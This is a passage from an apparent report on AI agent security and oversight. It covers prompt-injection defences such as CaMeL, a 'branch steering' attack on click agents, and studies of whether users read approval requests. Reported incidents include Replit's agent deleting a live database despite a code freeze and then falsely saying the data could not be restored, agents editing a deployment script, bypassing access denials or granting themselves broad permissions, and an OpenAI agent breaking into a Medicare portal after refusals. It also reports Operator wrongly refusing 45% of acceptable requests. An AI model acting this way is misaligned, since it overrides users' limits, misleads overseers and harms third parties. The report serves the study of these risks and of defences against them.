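A company can also limit the damage a successful attack can do. In the 2025 pilot, users could restrict Claude to particular websites, and Anthropic blocked whole categories of sites, such as financial services. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out unless the task requires an account. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib asked why a browser would need to be able to open someone's email to summarise a Reddit discussion. Such limits apply the principle of least privilege to browsing, and they work even if the model is completely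 fooled.

A list of approved sites does not help much if strangers can write on those sites. The Comet attack used Reddit, Gmail and Perplexity, all of which a user might reasonably approve. It would have failed if the agent had been limited to Reddit for that task, but a user who wants an agent to read email and update a calendar has to give it access to both.

Permissions for specific actions are more precise. *ceLLMate* (2025) describes a system in which the browser enforces a policy for each site, outside the model. On GitLab, for instance, a policy could let an agent comment on an issue but not create an access token. To test the worst case, the researchers replaced the agent with 12 scripts that directly pursued an attacker's goals, and the system blocked all 12. However, the experiment covered only two tasks on one site, and somebody has to write the policies. The system also relies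 on checking the requests a browser sends, and a desktop program may have no equivalent point where actions can be checked.

### Separating instructions from data with CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), tries to add the separation between instructions and data that language models lack. It develops an idea that Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans the work without access to untrusted text, and a second model, which has no tools, reads that text.

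Suppose the user asks the agent to send the latest invoice to the accountant whose address is in the meeting notes. The planning model sees only this request and writes a short program, roughly like this:

```
notes = open_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_reader("Find the accountant's address", notes)
invoice = get_latest_invoice()
send_email(to=address, attachment=invoice)
```

A separate program, the interpreter, runs the four lines in order. If someone has hidden the instruction "delete all invoices" in the notes, it may affect the reading model's output, but that model can't delete anything. The planning model never receives the instruction, so it can't add that step to the plan. Researchers call this control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted text can't introduce actions outside the plan.

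The attacker can still change the data. Hidden text in the notes could make the reading model return the attacker's address, and the program would send the invoice there. Willison's original design had this weakness, so CaMeL's interpreter records where each value came from. Because `address` came from an untrusted file, a security policy can require the user's approval for the email unless the recipient is already known.

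In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), researchers with a competing design reran CaMeL with its policy checks switched off, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack. One task in the same tests asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. No design can fully separate instructions from data in that task, because the user has asked the agent to treat the data as instructions.

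### The cost in completed tasks

The planning model must write its program without seeing the files' contents, so it can't change its approach when something unexpected turns up. Estimates of how much this hurts task performance vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a survey, says CaMeL maintains "comparable task performance". *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, in which agents use commands for services such as email and calendars. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own defence.

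Those researchers had an interest in the result and had to adapt CaMeL to their setup, which may have lowered its score. But *The LLMbda Calculus* also reports a "utility collapse" with the policy checks on. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation for the disagreement. They tested an extended version of CaMeL with five models. The loss of utility tended to shrink as the models became more capable and was modest for the strongest, presumably because better planners can anticipate more of what they are not allowed to see.

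CaMeL also needs more computing. With GPT-4o, the median task used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as with an undefended agent, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). People have to write and maintain the security policies as well, and users may start approving everything if the policies require approval too often.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap, which affects systems that divide work among several agents. They protected three agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction. The coordinating agent included the summary in its request to a third agent. The third agent trusted the whole request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Passing the summary through a separate channel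 for untrusted data closed the gap.

### CaMeL for agents that click

The design suits screen agents poorly because they normally decide each click based on the latest screenshot. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts it by having the planner write instructions in advance for every situation it can predict. The plan might include checking for a cookie banner, closing it if there is one, then finding the search box. A separate vision model looks at the screen and answers each of the plan's checks, but cannot add steps. The average plan had 41 commands and 40 branches, compared with about five commands and four branches for AgentDojo tasks.

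The researchers tested the design with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 109 OSWorld tasks, apparently those the unprotected agent had completed. The protected agent completed 57% of them with five attempts at each, and 28% with one. In a real account, where only a single attempt counts, a user should expect the protected agent to fail at nearly three quarters of the tasks it could otherwise do. More capable planning models would probably reduce these failures, since the best of nine did noticeably better than the rest in a small comparison.

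The adapted system also remained open to an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. The attacker makes an advertisement look like a cookie banner. The plan already includes closing any cookie banner, so the vision model finds the fake one and the system clicks on it, which opens the attacker's site. The attacker can thus redirect the system without adding a step to the plan.

CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here. The interpreter can identify a call to `send_email` as sending an email, but a click at pixel (640, 720) could close a banner or approve a payment. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and having a second model confirm each click, but their attacks got past both checks.

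### Whether the problem can be solved

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and acknowledged that agent mode in Atlas "expands the security threat surface". But it expected continuous testing and retraining to make attacks harder and more expensive, and it hoped users would eventually trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. Schneier also considers prevention impossible in the general case but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks.

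Seven months after OpenAI's statement, the Opus 5 results gave optimists better evidence. The Decoder suggested in its headline that the model might have solved the problem for browsers, and Anthropic's Boris Cherny called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic itself claims only that its safeguards stop current attacks, and says they will have to keep changing.

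Part of the disagreement is about what "solved" means. People live with phishing and card fraud because losses are limited, banks can reverse many payments and criminals get caught. By that standard, an attack rate close to zero could be good enough for many tasks, if it holds up against attackers outside the company. Willison wants the standard that programmers apply to SQL injection, where a correct design rules out the attack. CaMeL comes closest to that, but its guarantee covers only the steps in the plan and the data that someone has written a policy for, and it makes the agent less capable.

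The answer may therefore depend on the job. An agent that compares public prices while logged out can do little damage if a page misleads it. If the same agent reads suppliers' emails and can also pay their invoices, one successful attack could empty the firm's account, even if the average success rate is low.

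## When an agent must ask before acting, from Operator to Replit

An agent can pay the wrong person by misreading a name, even when no one is attacking it. Developers try to limit such mistakes mainly by making the agent ask before acting. OpenAI designed its first computer-use agent, Operator, to do this and published figures on how well the approach worked. Six months after Operator's release, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it not to change anything.

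### Operator's safeguards

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 to subscribers of its Pro plan in the United States. The agent worked in its own browser on a remote machine. To decide when it should stop, OpenAI sorted users' requests and the agent's actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) and OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describe four safeguards that involve the user:

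| Safeguard | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Placing an order, sending an email, deleting a calendar event | Operator asks before the action |
| Takeover | Passwords, payment details, CAPTCHAs | The user types, and Operator takes no screenshots |
| Watch mode | Email and financial sites | Operator pauses if the user leaves the page or becomes inactive |
| Refusal | Bank transfers, share trading, decisions on job applications | Operator declines the task |

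*ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes the confirmation rule OpenAI gave the model. Operator had to ask before the final step of any task with "external side effects", but not before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart. If a user wanted shoes, Operator could search, choose a pair and open the checkout page without asking, but it had to ask before paying. Adept's Workflows had let users step through every action while testing, which took much more of their time.

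The rule works well when the only risky step comes last. It is less clear for a task like moving a hotel booking, where the agent might cancel the old room before it finds that the hotel is full on the new dates.

OpenAI also made Operator very cautious. In a standard test, Operator wrongly refused 45% of acceptable requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o.

### How many errors the questions prevented

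OpenAI first ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight within a few minutes. In the other five, which were harder to undo or possibly severe, the model emailed the wrong person, twice removed labels from many emails at once, ordered the wrong food, and set a medication reminder for the wrong date.

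Across 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, Operator with its safeguards asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but did not explain how it calculated this.

A simple formula shows what the estimate implies. If the agent asks in a fraction $r$ of the cases where it should, and the user catches a fraction $c$ of the errors when asked, the share of errors prevented is

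$$R = r\,c$$

With $r = 0.92$ and $R = 0.90$, $c$ must be about 0.98, so users would have to notice almost every mistake that Operator showed them. That is plausible for an email addressed to a stranger, but less so for the medication reminder, where a user who glances at the question might see a familiar drug name and miss the wrong date.

### What replaced Operator

In May 2025 OpenAI moved Operator to a model based on o3. OpenAI (2025) reported that in a test, the new version asked before acting in 94% of the cases where it should have, and in all of the financial transactions. In July 2025 ChatGPT agent replaced Operator. It combined Operator's browser with a terminal and access to sources such as Google Drive.

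OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives ChatGPT agent a confirmation rate of 91.0%, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The rate was higher for the most serious actions, at 100% for financial transactions and for changing who can open a file, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. The card also lists overall rates of 90.8% and 92.1% for the two versions of Operator, slightly below the figures OpenAI had published earlier. The overall rates are too close to rank the three agents.

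Refusals changed more. The o3 version of Operator declined 98% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, while ChatGPT agent declined 89%. A safeguard can therefore weaken when a company replaces the model, even if the product's rules stay much the same.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures what agents did, not only whether they asked first. OpenAI gave them tasks in realistic workplace software for email, messaging, project management and sales. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a written policy that told the model when to get the user's approval.

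| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Disclosure of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. Astra was already much more careful, so the policy made less difference. It did not reduce Astra's disclosures of private data, perhaps because an agent won't ask before sharing information it fails to recognise as private. OpenAI designed these tasks to invite mistakes, so the rates should be lower in ordinary use.

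At the end of September 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, handles recurring work and follows up by email, text message or Slack. A user can't keep watching an agent that works all day, so its safety depends more on what it does between requests for approval.

A long-running agent can also apply an old permission to a new task. OpenAI tested this by giving dots a first task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one. The agent's permissions often changed along the way without the user saying so. The agents overstepped in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten, although never with severe consequences. In a separate test, they responded correctly in all 17 cases where a permission changed explicitly, so users would do well to state when a permission ends.

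### How Replit's agent deleted a live database

Replit's agent builds and runs software from plain-language instructions. It works mainly through code and commands rather than by clicking, but it can also misuse the access a customer gives it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an application. His posts and the press reports describe the following sequence:

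1. Lemkin declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing in the software should change. The agent also had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to the San Francisco news site SFist (2025).
2. The agent deleted the production database, the one that holds an application's live data, without showing him the change first.
3. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data with a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state. It said it had destroyed every version of the database.
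4. Lemkin got the data back anyway. In a post quoted by LatestLY, a news site, he wrote that the rollback did work. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual.
5. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it "unacceptable" and offered a refund.

The agent's false answer could have done more lasting damage than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still recover. A passage quoted by the technology site The Stack, apparently from Replit's own documentation, says that a rollback includes database changes. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either invented its answer or did not know its recovery options.

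According to Tom's Hardware, the agent also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the damage at 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes. This is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model asked to explain its actions writes a plausible explanation, and panic is how a person might explain such a mistake. A log of the agent's commands and a list of its permissions would be much more informative.

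Newer models report their work more honestly, at least in OpenAI's tests. In one test, the model was given a task that normally requires a web search, but the search tool did not work. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in its final answer 77.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for Astra. Even with the better model, a customer who has lost data should check the backups directly before accepting the agent's claim that they are gone.

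Masad announced three fixes. Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one, improve its rollback system, and add a "planning-only" mode in which users could discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. He also acknowledged the complaints about the code freeze.

### Instructions and enforced limits

Lemkin's code freeze was an instruction in the text the model received, so it made a deletion less likely but not impossible. Separating the databases enforces a limit, because an agent with a password only for the development database can't delete the live one, whatever the model writes.

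The more actions an agent takes, the more likely it is to break an instruction at least once. If it does so once in 10,000 actions on average, and each action is independent, it has a 39% chance of doing so at least once in 5,000 actions. A better model or a clearer instruction lowers this risk, but an enforced limit blocks the forbidden action every time, provided that someone has set it up correctly and the agent can't change it.

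Agents sometimes change such limits. OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks based on its employees' past work and had a model look for misbehaviour. The model raised 34 flags on Astra's responses for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, and 73 on GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one case, the user asked Astra to put emergency changes into a live system. The deployment script accepted only the main version of the code, so Astra edited the script to allow an exception and tried to deploy. In another, the application blocked Astra from adding test users, so Astra tried to write them directly into the database.

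Software enforced these rules, but Astra had enough access to get around them. A limit has to be set where the agent can't change it, for example in an account that only an administrator can change, or else it depends on the agent choosing to comply, as an instruction does.

Enforced limits also block useful work. An agent without access to the live database can't repair a wrong customer record there, so a person has to do it. Separating the databases doesn't protect the development copy, where the agent could still destroy a week's work. A reliable rollback helps recover that work, so Replit had good reason to work on both separation and rollback.

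### Agents that carry on regardless

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several incidents of what the company calls "overeager" behaviour, in which its coding agent did harm, or tried to, while attempting to help. When a user asked it to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project, it deleted branches on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. When another user said "cancel my job", the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else.

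OpenAI tested what agents do when they meet an obstacle, such as an "access denied" message, during ordinary office work. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. In a second test, another model rejected the agent's command and told it not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol still tried to get around this in 5% of attempts, and Astra never did. The two tests used different tasks, but the results suggest that agents obey an explicit refusal more reliably than an error message whose meaning they have to infer.

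*Just Do It!?* (2025) studies blind goal-directedness, a similar problem in which a computer-use agent keeps pursuing a goal when the situation should make it stop or reconsider. A language model judges whether the agent behaved this way in each attempt and whether it fully achieved the harmful or blindly pursued objective. An agent that sets out to delete the wrong folder but can't find the menu would meet only the first criterion.

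As in the prompt-injection tests, counting attempts separately from completed harm prevents an agent from looking safe just because it tried to do harm and failed. The reviewing model is told to flag an attempt when in doubt, so it probably overstates how often agents attempt harm. Its answers are more useful for comparing agents than for predicting how often an office will see such behaviour.

### Whether people read what they approve

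The best recent evidence on approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask users before it ran most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic had earlier reported 93%.

If 97% of the commands were safe, an attentive user would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless. To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what the testers understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

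If Operator's users had been equally inattentive, its confirmations would have prevented $0.92 \times 0.136$, or about 13%, of the errors, instead of the 90% that OpenAI estimated. That comparison is too harsh on Operator, because most people can judge "Send this email to Maria?" more easily than a line of code, and Operator asked less often. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the practice environment. But the experiment shows that people can answer a confirmation request without considering it carefully.

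Anthropic found that 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for typed system commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A company that requires approval for every step may therefore end up with less supervision than one that requires it only occasionally.

Users paid more attention to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval. Some users probably just wanted a different design, but even they had read the plan.

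### Asking only about risky steps

Supporters of human approval can reply that these results count only against asking too often. Claude Code's "auto mode" follows this reasoning. Anthropic made it the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026 and announced in October that it would do the same in most Claude apps.

In auto mode, Claude Code can read and search files without approval. It can also edit files inside the user's project, because developers normally keep earlier versions and can undo the edits. A separate model checks most other actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

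On the commands from the experiment, the automatic check did far better than the testers:

| Who blocked the dangerous command | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the automatic check | 137 |
| Only the automatic check | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The check alone blocked 89.0% of the commands. Adding the testers' decisions would have raised this to 89.6%, so having a person also review every command would have added almost nothing in this experiment. People might do better if they reviewed only the few commands for which the check's result was uncertain, but Anthropic did not test that.

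These figures come from Anthropic, which is promoting its own product. In an earlier, less favourable Anthropic test, the check missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

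Even an agent that asks less often needs to ask questions that users can easily understand. The testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, even early in a session. Users can see what they would lose when an agent asks "Delete all customer records from the live database?", but if it asks to run a line of code, they have to work out the effect themselves.

The agent also has to wait for a person to answer. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity challenges in which it could attack targets outside its assignment. OpenAI's card reports that Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead (27%) when it had received only automated messages. The program around the model can prevent this by holding the action until a person presses a button, so the model never has to judge whether a reply counts as consent.

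### Permissions for an expense report

Suppose an employee returns from a business trip and asks an agent to file the expenses. The agent needs receipts from email, a card statement and the company's expense software. The employee's own accounts would also let it do much more. Under least privilege, the permissions might look like this:

| Step | Access needed | Can someone undo it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
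| Read the expense rules | View one policy page | Nothing changes | Allow |
| Collect receipts | Read one email folder | Nothing changes, but a leak would be permanent | Allow for that folder only |
| Log in to the bank | The bank password | Not if someone misuses the password | Forbid; the employee downloads the statement |
| Match receipts with charges | Read the downloaded statement | Nothing changes | Allow |
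| Fill in the claim and attach receipts | Edit a draft | Yes | Allow |
| Ask the hotel for a missing receipt | Send an email | No | Ask |
| Submit the claim | Submit in the employee's name | Only until a manager approves it | Ask |
| Change the account for repayment | Edit payment details | Perhaps not after the money has gone | Forbid |
| Approve the claim | A manager's rights | Not reliably after payment | Forbid |
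| Delete the receipt emails | Delete mail | Only for a limited time | Forbid |

Letting an agent read a mailbox is risky even though reading changes nothing. The mailbox may contain medical letters and salary details, and any message from a stranger could contain a prompt injection. Restricting the agent to one folder reduces both risks and takes the employee a minute of sorting.

A rough calculation can help with the choice between allowing and asking. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent gets a step wrong, $L$ the cost of the mistake, $c$ the chance that the employee catches it when asked, and $t$ the cost of the interruption. Asking is worthwhile when

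$$p\,c\,L > t$$

Suppose the employee's time costs $40 an hour and a question takes 30 seconds, so $t$ is about $0.33. If the finished claim has a 10% chance of containing an error that costs $60 to sort out, and the employee would catch half of such errors, asking before submission saves $3 on average. One field of the draft might have a 1% chance of containing a mistake that costs $1 to correct, so asking about it would save half a cent on average. The agent should fill in the fields without asking.

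Forbidding a step makes sense when too much risk would remain even if the agent asked first. Suppose an agent had a 1% chance of entering the wrong repayment account, and the mistake would cost $1,200. If an employee reviewing the change caught half of such errors, the expected loss would still be $6. If the employee caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it would be more than $10. Changing the account personally would take the employee about a minute, or $0.67. All these inputs are invented except the testers' rate, but fairly large changes to them would not alter the order of the results.

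The table has little effect if the agent only receives it as text while logged in to the employee's full account. The agent could still click Submit, and it would ask first only if the model followed the instruction. Some expense programs enforce the limit by letting an assistant prepare claims but not submit them. If the mail service can't limit the agent to one folder, the employee can forward the receipts to a separate mailbox and connect the agent only to that.

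If the expense software has no assistant role, the agent can fill in a copy of the form, such as a spreadsheet, and the employee can then enter or import the result and press Submit. This takes longer than approving a message, but the agent can never submit the claim itself. Operator's takeover mode similarly left passwords for the user to enter.

When the agent asks for approval to submit an expense report, it should show the employee the total, the number of receipts, any charge without a receipt and the account that will receive the money. The employee was on the trip and will probably notice an extra hotel night, but is much less likely to catch it if the message says only "Ready to submit?"

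The agent should not choose its own permissions. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, but it chose a role with full administrative control, which auto mode blocked. In OpenAI's simulation, a user wanted an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available action across its connected services, turned off approval for individual actions and scheduled it to run. For the expense claim, the employee or an administrator should grant the access beforehand and remove it once the claim is in, so that the agent handling next month's claim doesn't already have access to the mailbox.

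## Whose permission counts in Amazon v. Perplexity and the Medicare case

A user can decide what an agent may do in an online account, but the company that runs the website may not want agents there at all. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 because Perplexity's Comet browser shopped in customers' accounts with their permission but against Amazon's wishes. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website. The agent had no account there, and no user had sent it to the site.

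### How Comet shopped on Amazon

Comet runs on the customer's own computer. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* explains how its agent, the Assistant, works together with Perplexity's servers. An order for printer paper would go roughly like this:

1. The customer, already logged in to Amazon, asks the Assistant to buy a pack of printer paper.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
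3. The servers send back an instruction, such as to click the search box and type "printer paper".
4. Comet carries out the instruction on the customer's computer, and the browser sends the search to Amazon.
5. Amazon sends the results to the browser, and the Assistant takes another screenshot.

Perplexity's servers choose the clicks, but only the customer's browser exchanges data with Amazon. Much of the case has turned on this detail.

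*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter to Perplexity from Amazon's lawyer, describes an earlier method that Perplexity tried, a November 2024 feature called "Buy with Pro". Perplexity placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed, which could make it hard for customers to return products. According to the letter, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies had agreed on terms.

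Amazon noticed Comet's agent in its store in August 2025. A browser normally sends each website its name, but Comet sent Google Chrome's. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent and blocked it when Perplexity refused. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a new version that got around the block. This is Amazon's account, written in preparation for a lawsuit.

### Amazon's claims and Perplexity's reply

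Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation or beyond the access granted. Amazon's complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), called Comet's visits a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick".

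Amazon had a good precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Facebook users had given Power Ventures their login details, but the court held that Facebook could still withdraw the company's access. Once Facebook had sent a letter telling Power Ventures to stop, further visits were unauthorised (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026).

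Kaba's letter also gave practical reasons for keeping undisclosed agents out. Comet might miss the best price or delivery option, and it didn't let customers add a product to an existing delivery. Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment details but disclaimed responsibility for their security. The letter also cited reports of prompt injection in Comet, a weakness Brave had demonstrated that summer.

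In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity said Amazon wanted to block Comet because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. Amazon could also be concerned about security, and an advertising motive would not reduce the security risk.

Perplexity mainly argued that a user's agent has the user's rights. In a blog post reposted by Sneos (2025), it wrote that the Assistant visits websites with "your credentials, your permissions, and your rights" and can do nothing the user can't. It concluded that an assistant must be "indistinguishable from you", so that companies cannot discriminate against people for their choice of software.

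That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Someone with a power of attorney can have the customer's rights at a bank and still have to give their own name. But Perplexity had a practical reason to worry about identification, because a site that can recognise an agent can also block it.

Amazon has compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits "Buy with Pro" better than Comet, because Perplexity acted as an intermediary between the customer and the shop in "Buy with Pro", while Comet customers order from their own accounts. Amazon's principle would also apply to its own product, Nova Act, when customers use it on other companies' sites.

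### The rulings so far

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet* quotes her finding of "strong evidence" that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this reasoning, an agent needs permission from both the customer and the site.

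The order barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon and required the company to destroy data it had collected there. But Chesney delayed the order for a week to let Perplexity ask the Ninth Circuit for a longer pause, and Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reported in early April that the injunction was on hold. In its opening brief, Perplexity argued that an agent shopping on Amazon does nothing different from a person visiting with a web browser. The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Mozilla and three other organisations supported Perplexity in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

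At the appeal hearing in June, Stockopedia reported, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Perplexity instead compared the Assistant to a browser's autofill function, which enters an address for the user. Amazon replied that autofill does not determine where to click next, whereas Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant instructions for moving around the store.

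The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August. The opinion, quoted at length by McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, gave two main reasons:

- The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it cannot be the one accessing Amazon. Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's directly, so the person accessing Amazon is the customer.
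- Under the rule of lenity, courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. The judges worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminally liable for using an agent.

The judges found that Amazon was unlikely to win because it had sued the wrong party under this law, so they did not have to decide whether Amazon's refusal outweighed the customer's permission. They limited the decision to the meaning of "access" and the facts before them, and said they were not setting up "a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

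The reasoning depends heavily on where the agent runs. According to JOLT Digest, published by a Harvard law journal, agents are increasingly moving from the user's computer to the provider's servers. OpenAI's Operator already worked that way in 2025. A customer who asked such an agent for printer paper might not notice a difference, but the provider's computer would contact Amazon directly. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) also points out that direct connections could change the result. The agent's location is an odd basis for a general rule, because the risks to the store and the customer's wishes would be much the same in both cases. It makes more sense as a way to decide the narrow question of who accessed a computer.

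On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* quotes Amazon calling Comet "uniquely reckless" in its request. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon then filed an amended complaint, on 21 September, that relied more on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The day before the filing, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Muse users saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was breaking the Conditions of Use that applied to their account.

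Perplexity asked Chesney's court to dismiss the amended suit. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that, at a hearing in November, the judge indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might be viable. Such a claim could avoid the main problem with Amazon's first case, because an employee who opens Amazon is clearly a person. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that the judge had removed parts of the suit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead. Amazon still has to prove them. If the assistant on those devices contacts Amazon from Perplexity's servers, the August ruling would offer Perplexity much less protection.

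### How OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal

In the Australian case, the developer had also set the task. The agent was researching public spending on medicine. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model, so the agent was not working for a customer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on government emails and text messages, adds that the agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

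The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, offers the portal mainly to researchers who need aggregated figures. When the portal refused some requests, the agent got around the refusals. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

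OpenAI later explained to Services Australia how the agent had done it. The agent found a way, without an account or password, to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The test file did no known harm, but it showed that the agent could write to the server as well as read from it.

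OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted data, or kept its access. An 18 September briefing for the responsible minister said the same, although Services Australia was still checking its own logs.

The documents show how slowly the news travelled (times are Australian Eastern):

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal (18 June in the United States) |
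| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past runs |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia notices the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | The government makes it public |

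OpenAI took about four weeks to report an incident it already knew about. The government then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office, partly because Services Australia had rated the incident low-impact. Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay, but according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he also wanted the investigation to find out why government systems had not detected the breach.

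### The October hearing and what followed

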